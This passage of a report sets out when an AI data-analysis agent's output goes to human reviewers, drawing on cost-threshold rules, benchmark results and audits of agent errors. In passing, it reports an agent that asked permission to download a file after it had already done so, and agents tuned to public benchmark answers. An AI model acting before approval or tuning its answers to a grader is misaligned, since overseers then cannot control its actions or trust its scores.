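The relevant human error rate is the rate on the tasks people receive. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *READY or Not* that this rate may change with the escalation rule, because a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases. If analysts get 35% of the hard tier wrong, the cut-off for that tier falls to 55%, and an agent with 60% accuracy keeps the work. The expected cost per task is 4.0 with the agent and 4.5 with the person. The rule picks the option with the lower expected cost, but it doesn't consider refusing the request or assigning two analysts.

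Shaikh's threshold for handing over to a stronger model has the same form, q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from an error. If the first model is still working, the threshold also rises with the cost of finishing, because handing over avoids that cost. Waiting can still be worthwhile, since the next step may show whether the model is on the right track.

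### Costs that differ between tasks

The basic rule gives every error the same cost, but a doubled revenue figure does far more damage than a rounding error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which adds up the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and rejects the case if the total is higher than the cost of rejection. Suppose 2.9% of the agent's answers in the easy tier contain a small error costing 5, and 0.1% contain a serious one costing 2,000. The expected loss is about 2.1 per task, so the easy tier should go to a person if human work costs less than that, even though the agent is right 97% of the time.

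Sometimes the stakes are clear from the request. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, and therefore the cut-off, can vary from case to case. A company could vary the cost of errors in the same way. If a wrong number in an informal chat costs twice as much as the analyst's work, the cut-off is 50%. In a board paper, the same wrong number might cost 100 times as much as the analyst's work, which would raise the cut-off to 99%. Anthropic's requirement for human sign-off on anything bound for its leadership is a simpler rule of this type.

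Rare, severe errors are hard to include in an average because a company may have few or no past examples. Chatrath and colleagues suggest adding a separate limit on risk, such as a maximum probability for a specified severe error. Another option is to limit the average loss in the worst few percent of cases (conditional value at risk). Either limit can require human work on a task that would stay with the agent if only average cost were considered.

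The cost of human work also varies by task. If a hard task takes a person five times as long as an easy one, c_l is 5 and the cut-off for a faultless person falls from 90% to 50%. The agent would then keep the hard tier, because its 60% success rate is above the cut-off. Rules that send the longest tasks to people can therefore be wrong, because those tasks are also the most expensive for people to do. A cheaper form of human involvement may be better than giving the whole task to either the person or the agent.

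### Checking an answer or redoing the work

*GDPval* models a workflow in which an expert tries the AI model once, reviews its work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time a person needs to do the task, and w is the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work to an expert's. If we ignore M, this workflow saves time when w is above R/H, which is 27% with the benchmark's averages. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises all work that isn't good enough.

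Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model a worker can do the task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Checking catches only some of the AI's errors, and the worker redoes the task after finding one. Let v be the cost of a review and d the share of wrong answers that it catches. If the person makes no errors when redoing the work and never rejects a right answer, the expected cost of review is:

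v + (1 − p)[d·c_l + (1 − d)c_w]

The next table uses the original costs and sets v at 0.27, the ratio from *GDPval*. It assumes that reviewers catch 70% of wrong answers.

| Tier | Accept | Review | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (97%) | **0.30** | 0.38 | 1 |
| Medium (88%) | 1.20 | **0.71** | 1 |
| Hard (60%) | 4.00 | 1.75 | **1** |

The company should now accept answers with more than about a 96% chance of being right, review those between 80% and 96%, and have a person take over below 80%. Takeover becomes cheaper than review for the medium tier if reviewers catch fewer than about 44% of errors, and review is cheaper even for the hard tier if they catch every error.

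The reviewer must also decide how long to spend checking each draft. *Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search in which each extra minute raises the chance of finding an error by less than the one before. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and a missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about six minutes per draft for an agent that is wrong 3% of the time, 13 minutes at 12% and 19 minutes at 40%.

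In all three cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. A better agent therefore shortens the reviewer's work without making the final reports more accurate, until the agent is good enough to need no checking. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has reached that point, a company would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. The rate of remaining errors is constant because of how the reviewer is assumed to search for them, and it would vary under other search patterns.

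Here too, the harm from misjudging the agent's error rate depends on whether the reviewer's estimate is too low or too high. For an agent that is wrong 12% of the time, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of that spends less time checking but loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task once missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times too high loses about seven minutes. *Counting the Bandages* tested misplaced trust in an experiment where AI reviewers checked figures in briefs against company filings. When the prompt understated the error rate by a factor of ten, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate.

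Reviewers may also have different costs from the company. Suppose an escaped error costs the company 10 but the reviewer only 3, and the reviewer also bears the time spent checking. For the medium tier, the reviewer's expected cost is 0.36 for accepting the answer unread and 0.46 for reviewing it, so the reviewer does better to accept it. That choice costs the company 1.20 instead of 0.71. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in the ability to spot errors can make a worker switch from careful checking to none. In their model, a more accurate AI system can make some workers' output worse because they stop checking the system's answers.

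### Limited reviewer time

The basic rule assumes that a person is available whenever takeover is worthwhile. Suppose a company receives 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard requests a week. With faultless analysts and a 90% cut-off, the 50 medium and hard requests should go to people, but the analysts may have time for only 25.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the best policy under such a limit ranks cases by how much the model's expected loss exceeds the person's. People take the highest-ranked cases until they reach the limit. In the example, a takeover avoids an expected loss of 4.0 for a hard request and 1.2 for a medium one, so the analysts should take all 20 hard requests and five of the medium ones.

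The requests where a takeover most reduces the expected error cost aren't always the hardest ones. If analysts get 35% of hard requests and 2% of medium requests wrong, a takeover reduces the expected error cost by 0.5 for a hard request and 1.0 for a medium one, so analysts should take the medium requests first.

Okati and colleagues limit the share of cases that people handle, but an analytics team has a limited number of hours. If a hard request takes five hours and a medium one takes one, faultless analysts save 0.8 per hour on hard requests and 1.2 per hour on medium ones, so the medium tier again has priority even though each hard request saves more.

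### Errors repeated across many reports

The rule also treats each answer as affecting only one report. Suppose the shop's manager saves the agent's program and uses it for 12 monthly reports. If the program double-counts orders with two parcels, all 12 totals may be wrong, and the error costs 120 instead of 10. A person has to write a correct program only once, at a cost of 1, so the cut-off rises from 90% to 99.2%, and even an easy task with a 97% success rate should go to a person.

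The calculation is different if the agent writes a new program every month and its errors are independent. On average, 0.36 of the 12 reports will be wrong, the same as with the saved program. But each program now produces only one report, so the cut-off for each report stays at 90%. The chance of at least one wrong report is 31%, compared with 3% for the saved program, whose reports are either all right or all wrong.

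A repeated error can be harder to notice. If every month's total is about 14% too high, for example, the trend looks normal. Separate programs can also share an error, as six did in the eye-disease study. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues don't treat repeated runs of one task as independent cases when they test an escalation rule.

### Thresholds by tier and by case

Setting a threshold by tier means assuming that every task in the tier has the same chance of success. Suppose the medium tier contains two kinds of task that look alike in advance. The agent succeeds on 98% of the first kind, which makes up four-fifths of the tier, and on 48% of the second. The average is still 88%, so if the person makes no errors and the cut-off is 90%, a rule by tier sends every task in the tier to a person, at a cost of 1 each.

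If a signal could identify the difficult tasks, the agent could send only those to a person and keep the rest. The average cost would fall to 0.36 per task, and people would do a fifth of the work. If the signal missed half of the difficult tasks, the cost would be 0.78, still less than with the rule by tier. If it missed all of them, the company would accept every answer at an average cost of 1.2, more than with the rule by tier. In this example, a signal without false alarms costs less than the rule by tier if it catches at least about a quarter of the difficult tasks.

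A threshold based only on average accuracy doesn't account for how well an agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which can differ between equally accurate agents. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, which asked questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to meet a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

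A company can also train a separate model to estimate the chance that an answer is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, using signals such as whether the LLM reports a lack of evidence. It then uses cases kept out of training to set the threshold, weighing missed errors against reviewers' time and wages. This avoids relying on the LLM's stated confidence alone, but requires past cases with known right answers.

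The difficulty tier can help correct an unreliable case signal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Each difficulty tier could likewise have its own threshold. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 70% of the time on hard ones, a company with a 90% cut-off should accept the easy ones and escalate the hard ones. However, each additional tier leaves fewer past results for setting its threshold.

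## Benchmarks with graded tasks: how error rates change with difficulty

A company with few past results can get a first estimate of its agent's error rates from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. Some benchmarks group tasks by difficulty, and others report scores by type of task or by dataset. Agents do far better on the easiest tasks than on the hardest. Scores rise so quickly that each one should be cited with its date.

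### From easy tasks to hard ones

One of the steepest drops in accuracy appears in DABstep, a payments benchmark that Adyen and Hugging Face published in June 2025. A typical easy question is which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. A harder one is how a merchant's fees would change if it moved to another business category. Answering it requires a table of payments, a file of fee rules and a manual. Each question has one right answer, and a program checks the agent's answer against it, allowing for differences in formatting and tiny numerical differences.

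Egg and colleagues tested 16 models in early 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 76.39% on the easy tier and 14.55% on the hard tier, so its error rate rose from about 24% to 85%, even though its hard-tier score was the best of any model tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better than o4-mini on easy tasks (77.78%) but solved only 5.03% of the hard ones. A company that compared the two models only on easy tasks would have missed this gap.

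The agents did well on formulas that the documentation spelled out. They failed more often when the documentation only implied a rule, or when they had to combine several rules. Some lost marks for wrong rounding or list separators, which a human reader might forgive. Egg and colleagues regard the scores as a lower bound, because they used plain standard prompts and limited most models to ten steps.

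Scores fall more gradually across the three difficulty tiers of AIDABench, whose tasks involve answering questions, making charts or producing spreadsheet files. Yang and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2026 and published scores by tier, counting the best of three attempts and giving partial credit for charts.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 71% | 51% |
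| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 68% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 84% | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Instruct) | 64% | 44% | 12% |

These figures overstate the agents' performance in practice, since a user with three different answers wouldn't know which one is right. With a single attempt, Sonnet 4.5's overall score falls from 71% to 59%. Even with three attempts, the two leading models fail on 13–16% of easy tasks, which is above the 10% that a company with a 90% cut-off would accept.

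As in DABstep, the models differ most on hard tasks. The small Qwen model trails Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on the easy tier and 38 on the hard tier. A table of success rates by tier therefore applies to one model only, and a company that switches to a cheaper model has to test that model on the hard tier.

Even at the same error rate, some kinds of output need more checking than others. Of Sonnet 4.5's chart errors, 84% were garbled non-English text, which any reader would notice. But 67% of its errors in answering questions were calculation errors. In one such case, a model repeatedly failed to find the cell with a figure for high schools in one region, then took a number from a summary of the workbook and reported 4,000 instead of 800.

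### How quickly the hard tiers fell

By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 37% on DABstep's hard tier and GPT-5 28%, according to Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard*, a page that collects benchmark results. Wizwand's *data analysis* page lists Google's agent DS-STAR at 45% on hard tasks and 88% on easy ones. In August 2026, Hex's *Introducing DataBench* reported a DABstep score of 89% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If that score covers all 450 tasks, Haiku must have solved at least 87% of the hard ones, because only 16% of the tasks are easy.

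A small model could overtake Sonnet 4.5 because its developers had arranged for reusable functions to be written in advance. NVIDIA announced in March that its agent had taken first place on DABstep (*Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist*, 2026). According to daily.dev's summary of the announcement, a large model first wrote a library of functions from representative tasks, which Haiku 4.5 then used to answer questions. Gao (2026), in *Beyond Fine-tuning*, describes a similar method behind an earlier leading entry from the database company OceanBase. That agent tried competing versions of its logic, compared their results with reference answers and kept the best-performing ones.

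Such preparation helps especially in DABstep, where a function that solves one hard core question can solve about 16 tasks. The 89% therefore shows how an agent can perform on recurring questions, such as those in a company's monthly reports, after somebody has worked out the method and tested it against known answers. The plain-prompt scores are a better guide for new questions.

Adyen and Hugging Face have stopped independently validating new DABstep entries ahead of a second version of the benchmark. Their *DABStep Leaderboard* still lists the entries they validated earlier, but new submissions can only go in the unvalidated ranking.

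Scores rose even faster on *Data Agent Benchmark*, from EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL. It began with 54 questions on 12 datasets, and in March 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 38% correctly. In June, the leaderboard submission *LabRat* (esagduyu, 2026) reported 58% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, according to Hex, recent attempts were scoring around 85% or more.

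At about the same time, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, reported a best score of only 57%, for GPT-5.5, after expanding the benchmark to 104 questions on 17 datasets. The question counts imply that they added five datasets with ten questions each. GPT-5.5 averaged 45% on those five and 63% on the other twelve, so harder questions explain part of why this score is lower. The rest of the gap may come from work that entrants put into their agents, since the original questions and answer-checking scripts are public.

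A rule set in mid-2025 that sent every question with several data sources to a person would now send people a lot of work that a well-prepared agent gets right. But the agent's 89% success rate is still just below a 90% cut-off. At 89%, leaving the work with the agent is cheaper only if an error costs less than about nine times as much as having a person do the work.

### Which data cause failures

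Ma and colleagues designed their questions after interviewing six companies that were building data agents. They added the defects these companies described to public datasets. For instance, they changed identifiers so that the same book was "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another, and they moved publication dates and publishers' names from their own columns into sentences. Every question requires data from at least two databases. Three agents tried each question five times, and the scores varied widely between datasets.

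| Dataset | Tables | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 2 | 3 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Stock market | 2,754 | 5 | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| US government spending | 6 | 10 | 34% | 50% | 40% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 6 | 10 | 8% | 18% | 12% |
| Patents | 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number of tables is a poor guide to difficulty here. All three agents did well with 2,754 stock-market tables but never correctly answered a question about the patent data, which fill only two tables. The patent dates appear inside sentences in many forms, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and the agents wrote search patterns that covered only some of them. In a set of cancer records, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". Code like this produces wrong results without an error message.

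A company can often recognise this danger before the run by asking whether the answer depends on values in free text. If it does, the company could send the question to a person or give the agent a tested tool for extracting dates. Some of these datasets have only two or three questions, though, so their scores are rough guides at best.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the agents' wrong answers. In 57% of cases the agent carried out a sound plan badly, in 31% the plan itself was wrong, and in 11% the agent used the wrong data. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5's classification in only 20 of 30 cases. A second model's classification put bad execution at 44% and wrong plans at 42%, with wrong data again seldom the cause. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent used the right tables would therefore miss most errors, and the note on sources that Anthropic attaches to each answer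 would do little to expose them.

A short run can mean that the agent missed a problem in the data. In the government spending data, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took fewer steps when nobody told them about the damaged identifiers. Gemini's average fell from about 49 tool calls to 23. The agents didn't notice the damage, so they skipped the work it required and gave wrong answers. Long runs could still serve as a warning that a task is hard. Google Research's *DS-STAR* reports that its agent needed an average of 5.6 rounds of refinement for hard DABstep tasks and 3.0 for easy ones.

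Cleaning data was also the main obstacle in *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where more runs went wrong during data preparation than during the analysis that followed. The benchmark includes 57 data-analysis tasks from sources such as GitHub and Kaggle. In these tasks the agent has to explore, check and repair the data before analysing it, whereas many benchmarks supply clean tables. In results published in July 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved about 39% of the tasks, averaged over three attempts.

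In one failed run, the agent misread the cleaning rules in a README file and dropped every row in which the number of doctors was missing. This left another table it needed with no rows. A simple check for empty tables would have caught the error. A partly wrong cleaning step would be harder to detect because it would leave a table of believable size.

Xi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones handle messy data better. In Hex's tests, an undocumented change to a sales channel's name made mobile orders appear to collapse. Of the 32 combinations of model and effort setting, 31 found the cause and repaired the trend. The models mostly coped with messy data when the request was clear, although Hex had expected such data to be a major source of failure.

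### Judgement and completeness

Hex, which sells analytics software, built DataBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks, inside its own product. The tasks concern a fictional office-supplies company. Its database has five columns that could be interpreted as revenue, three advertising platforms with conflicting totals, and customers with up to four identifiers each. The requests are vague, as real ones often are, and some ask the agent to make a decision rather than calculate a number.

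In August 2026 the models scored 75% on questions, 66% on open-ended decisions and 54% on "traps", where an obvious answer is wrong. Small models scored nearly as well as the best ones on questions but far worse on traps, so a test of only the easier work would again have missed most of the difference between models.

In one trap, the agent must list the customers to call about unpaid bills. Two billing systems have conflicting records of who owes money, and documented rules seem to support calling every customer whose records conflict. A separate payment record shows that most of these customers have already paid. Only Claude Opus 5 found this, while Claude Fable 5 presented the misleading evidence as proof.

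In a second example, Opus 5 correctly calculated that orders shipped in several boxes had more support requests, but it concluded that each extra box caused complaints. The warehouse splits orders when stock is short or scattered, and those stock problems also cause delays, so the data can't show whether the boxes or the delays are to blame. A reviewer who only recalculated the figures would miss this error, which is a reason to have a person judge causal claims even when the agent's arithmetic is reliable.

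Higher effort settings didn't always improve results. Opus 5 led the ranking at its "high" effort setting but did much worse at the two settings above it. For example, at medium effort it correctly answered that a customer who had cancelled an annual contract would lose access at the end of the paid term. At maximum effort it confirmed this rule across all 916 cancellations but still offered the cancellation date as a possible alternative. Hex regraded every run by hand to check that the decline was real. Fable 5 was the only model that improved consistently with effort.

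Hex has a commercial interest in showing that analytics is hard and requires good tools. It also used one of the competing models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge. The 54% score for traps is based on only ten tasks, fewer than the scores for questions and decisions. The choice of tasks alone could give that score a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the 12-point gap between traps and open-ended decisions could be due to chance.

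*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, gave agents running newer models 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete workbook or data file. Each answer has to meet about 11 criteria on average, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. On 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 29.1%. The median for 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

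Many tasks require a complete list with nothing extra. In one, a property manager wants a table of tenancies whose discounts are about to end or whose tenants can soon use a break clause to leave. Nine tenancies qualify. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with expiring discounts but omitted the three that qualify only through a break clause. These three are on a separate sheet, where a filter hides one of them.

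Every tenancy in the answer belonged there, so checking the table row by row would find no errors. The reviewer would have to search the workbook for missing tenancies, which is much of the original task. For requests like this, review may save little time compared with taking over. A safeguard that takes less work is to have the agent list every sheet, filter and comment in the file before it answers.

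Strict scoring also makes the results look worse than a count of individual mistakes would. An answer with a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 independent criteria has only about a 40% chance of meeting them all. Whether strict scoring is appropriate depends on how the answer will be used. A list of tenancies with three missing may be useless for a rent forecast but still save time for someone who plans to check the whole workbook.

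### Failures that cluster on particular tasks

*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) shows whether a model's failures are concentrated on a few tasks, like agent A's in the earlier example, or spread evenly, like agent B's. The testing company gave 26 models five attempts at each of 80 analytical tasks on real spreadsheets and documents.

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1, at 66%. If each task had the same 66% chance of success on every attempt, the share solved five times out of five would be:

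0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 13%

GPT-5.5's actual pass^5 was 50%, meaning it solved half of the tasks in all five attempts. It succeeded in about 32% of attempts on the other half, which brings its average to 66%. It therefore resembles agent A more than agent B.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 64% and solved 81% of the tasks at least once. It never solved the other 19%, and the 17-point gap between the two rates comes from tasks it solved on some attempts but not others.

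| | Right every time | Right sometimes | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if every task had a 64% chance | 11% | 89% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's results | 41% | 40% | 19% |

Clustering like this favours rules based on the type of task. Suppose, as before, that a person's work on a task costs 1, an error costs 10, and people make no mistakes. Accepting all of GPT-5.5's answers would cost an average of 3.4 per task, compared with 1 for giving every task to people. If the company could recognise the half of the tasks that GPT-5.5 always gets right, it could give people only the other half, at an average cost of 0.5 per task. If GPT-5.5 had the same 66% chance of being right on every task, dividing the tasks this way would not help, and people should do them all.

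The saving depends on how well the company can recognise the reliable tasks in advance. An unreliable task left with the agent has an expected error cost of 6.8, because the agent gets it wrong 68% of the time. If more than about 15% of the tasks in a class judged reliable are actually unreliable, the average error cost exceeds 1, and people should take over that class as well.

AA-AnalystAgent shows that failures cluster on individual tasks, but not that they cluster on types of task a company can recognise. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that they do, since success ranged from 0% on patents to 93% on book reviews. Artificial Analysis sorts its tasks into five kinds of work, from finding and totalling figures to valuing companies. A company could sort its own requests in a similar way, but it would still have to measure the agent's success rate for each kind.

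Five successes are also limited evidence that a task is safe. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds on all five 59% of the time, so the agent will eventually get some of the tasks in the "right every time" group wrong.

The way agents fail helps explain the clustering. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and then defended it. *Evals for Data Agents*, on hamel.dev, describes the same pattern in Data Agent Benchmark, where agents often kept to their first plan after the data contradicted it. If an agent tends to misread a request the same way each time, its repeated attempts will fail together.

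Other weaknesses vary by model. Kimi K3 misread specialist terms in 48% of its failures, compared with 23% for Grok 4.5, which more often substituted its own assumptions for the documents' content. A list of task types that need a person should therefore come from tests of the model in use. The effort setting matters too, since Opus 5 led AA-AnalystAgent's pass^5 ranking at maximum effort but had done poorly on DataBench.

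### From benchmark scores to a company's error rate

Benchmark builders often choose tasks because agents fail on them. Each professional who wrote tasks for GDP.xlsx started from work where AI models had already failed them, so the leading model's 62% failure rate applies to that kind of work, not to office spreadsheets in general. Hex likewise changed five tasks it had meant to be impossible, because Fable 5 kept finding correct solutions.

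The rates can still be useful if a company knows how common such work is. Suppose 90% of its requests are routine, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% resemble the tasks in GDP.xlsx, with an error rate of 62%. The overall error rate is 10.7%, and the harder requests account for more than half of the errors. If people handled those requests, the agent's error rate would fall to 5%. In the same way, an agent can be right about 95% of the time in everyday use, as Anthropic reports, and still fail most tasks in a hard benchmark.

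Wrong reference answers distort scores in both directions. Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used sets of database questions. On Adyen's Hugging Face page, a user disputed DABstep's reference answer to task 49. If the reference answers to all versions of one of the 23 core questions in DABstep's hard tier were wrong, a perfect agent would score only about 96% on that tier. An agent tuned to the reference answers could score higher by learning to give the wrong answers.

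Automatic grading can also be too lenient. The scripts in Data Agent Benchmark accept any response that contains the complete right answer, even if it also contains wrong information. A list of ten books with two that don't belong would pass there but fail under the rules of GDP.xlsx.

Several of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Yang and colleagues found that their judges agreed with experts on more than 95% of answers and spreadsheet files and on more than 90% of charts. Xi and colleagues measured 98.9% agreement. Hex reports that three runs of its judge agreed with each other 96% of the time, which measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy.

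A judge that errs 5% of the time is good enough to compare agents that succeed on about half of their tasks. It is much less useful near a high cut-off. If it errs equally often on right and wrong answers, an agent that is right 99% of the time will appear to score 94%, and one that is right 95% of the time, 90.5%. A company with a cut-off in this range needs people to check a sample of the grades.

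Public tasks can also end up in training data, or agents may look up the answers during a test. Ma and colleagues blocked internet access because the original labels for one of their datasets were available online. Artificial Analysis and Hex keep their tasks private, and Garre and colleagues released only three of their 70. Keeping tasks private protects the scores from leaks, but outsiders then can't check the reference answers or judge how closely the tasks resemble their own work.

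## Experiments and expert audits: where and how analyses go wrong

Benchmark scores show how often agents fail, but seldom which step went wrong or how far off the answer was. To find out, some researchers have changed a request one feature at a time or had a model repeat the same analysis, while others have read agents' code line by line. Their findings matter for escalation because two tasks with the same error rate can need different kinds of human help.

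### One request in four versions

Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, asked six agents for data from the US government's map of broadband access. The agents worked through a web browser for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model received a screenshot and chose to click or type. Each agent tried each request 25 times, except that Claude 3.5 missed the last request because Anthropic had withdrawn it.

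| Request | Complete success |
|---|---|
| A. Newest fibre data for Iowa, with the button to click | 52% |
| B. The same data, without naming the button | 46% |
| C. "All the fiber data for Iowa" | 0% |
| D. Number of Iowa locations that gained fibre each year from December 2022 to December 2024 | 0% |

Lovin and Wallsten used a regression to separate the effects. Vaguer instructions lowered complete success on the two simple requests by 8.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Needing several years of data cut the chance that an agent made any progress at all by 24 points, and needing analysis cut it by a further 37.

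Both estimates are rough. Only request D involved analysis, so the 37-point estimate comes from one question about Iowa. The 24-point estimate depends on how much credit an agent gets for a partial result on request C. In the paper's text, 85% of those runs count as having made some progress, but in its detailed results all of them count as failures.

Request C was also ambiguous. Most agents downloaded only the newest release, which is one reading of "all the fiber data". A person could have clarified in one line which releases to download. When request D specified the period, 55% of runs downloaded data for all three years, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. This comparison suggests that clear instructions matter a good deal when a request covers several files, although Lovin and Wallsten conclude that clarity matters little.

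The time a person needs for a task would have been a poor guide here to how hard the agents found it. Lovin and Wallsten could complete request C in 55 seconds, but the agents worked on it for about seven minutes and failed. In one run, OpenAI's agent asked for permission to download a file after it had already clicked the download button, so a refusal would have come too late.

The scores are out of date, because the models date from October 2024 to October 2025 and were improving fast. On request A, Claude 3.5 failed completely in 76% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4%. Working through a browser also limited the agents. On request D, some agents opened the very large files one at a time in a spreadsheet program, and none wrote a script. Gemini's tool could only browse the web, so it couldn't do the analysis. A data-analysis agent would count the locations in code, so the zero scores don't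 show how often it would succeed. A company can still copy the design by writing several versions of one of its own requests and seeing which change makes its agent fail.

### Twenty scripts for one contest

An agent's work can also vary when the request stays the same. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 separate scripts for a 2016 statistics contest. Contestants had to estimate a treatment's effect on the people who received it, using data in which the treatment was not randomly assigned. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Each entry was a single script that had to analyse 7,700 datasets the contestants couldn't see. The model got the same instructions as the human teams.

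Perrett and colleagues divided the error on each dataset by the standard deviation of the outcome, then calculated the root mean square error across datasets. For comparison, statisticians regard a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations as large.

| Outcome | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Error above 100 billion standard deviations | 2 |
| Error of 1,160 or 2,573 | 2 |
| Error of 3.07 | 1 |
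| No extreme error | 12 |

The human experts' entries had errors with a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with 58 billion for the 17 scripts that ran. Without the two worst scripts it was still 709, almost entirely because of two others with errors of 1,160 and 2,573. The standard deviation therefore describes only the worst few scripts, and the counts in the table are more informative. A quarter of the scripts ran but gave wildly wrong results, while twelve had no extreme error.

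Squaring the errors also lets a few datasets dominate a script's score. If a script is perfect on 7,699 datasets and wrong by an amount E on the last one, its root mean square error is E/√7,700, or about E/88. The worst score, 219 billion, could therefore come from one error of about 19 trillion. The script's errors would then average 2.5 billion in one direction, close to the 2.6 billion that Perrett and colleagues report. This doesn't prove that the script usually worked, because errors in opposite directions that partly cancel could give the same figure. But a script that fails on only a few datasets in thousands could pass a trial on a dozen and still fail badly later.

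The causes were mistakes in statistical reasoning that didn't stop the code from running. Some scripts didn't follow the instructions about the form of the data, and others gave extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. All five extreme scripts used a form of inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people whose treatment was unlikely given their characteristics. Someone who had a 1% chance of getting the treatment they got is given a weight of 100, so small errors in the estimated chances can have large effects. The model wrote the code for this method from scratch each time. Eight other scripts used a tested software package for a different method, causal forests, and did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries.

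A rule that sent every script with a hand-written statistical method to a reviewer would have flagged nine of the 17 that ran, including all five extreme ones, and let through the eight that used the package. The rule is promising, but it was drawn in hindsight from 17 scripts by one model, so a company would have to test it on new work.

Perrett and colleagues argue that improving the prompt would take statistical expertise, so it would show the skill of the person writing it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model matches human experts, but it matters less for deciding who should do the work. If an expert can tell the agent in one minute which package to use, the company gets the benefit of that expertise without paying the expert to take over.

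The size of an error affects whether anyone notices it. Eight of the 20 scripts failed. Three stopped with an error message, and the other five each produced at least one estimate that was more than three standard deviations off, which a simple range check could flag. At the earlier prices (10 for an uncaught error, 1 for a person's work), the average cost per script would be 4.0 if all eight failures went uncaught and 0.4 if people redid all eight. The check works well here because there are 7,700 estimates to look at. A company with a single dataset has only one estimate, which may look normal even if it is wrong.

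Errors in the scripts' uncertainty estimates were harder to spot. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but the intervals from nearly all of the model's scripts, including the eight good ones, did so less often. Many human entries had the same fault, though it was usually less severe. A reader who sees one estimate and one interval can't tell that the interval is too narrow.

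The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the human entries came from specialists who chose to compete, while the model's scripts were first drafts that nobody selected or checked. Variation between teams also differs from variation between one model's repeated attempts. Codex 5.2 was the most advanced suitable model when Perrett and colleagues ran their test, but OpenAI has released several since. The 40% failure rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current agent or another kind of analysis.

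*CausalDS* (July 2026), a benchmark that tested more models on causal questions, found a different weakness. Its reasoning questions can be answered from a description of what causes what, while its data questions require work with data files. On its hard exam, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked near the top on the reasoning questions but among the worst on the data questions. On its more realistic exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked in the bottom half for reasoning and the top half for data work. A company that chose its agent by asking how it would approach an analysis could easily pick one that is poor at working with the data.

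### What experts found in the eye-clinic code

The same gap between planning an analysis and carrying it out appeared in the eye-disease study. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three prompts in three modes, ranging from a chat window to largely independent work on a computer, and repeated each combination three times. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan from the researchers. The published study's original analyst confirmed the audit's results.

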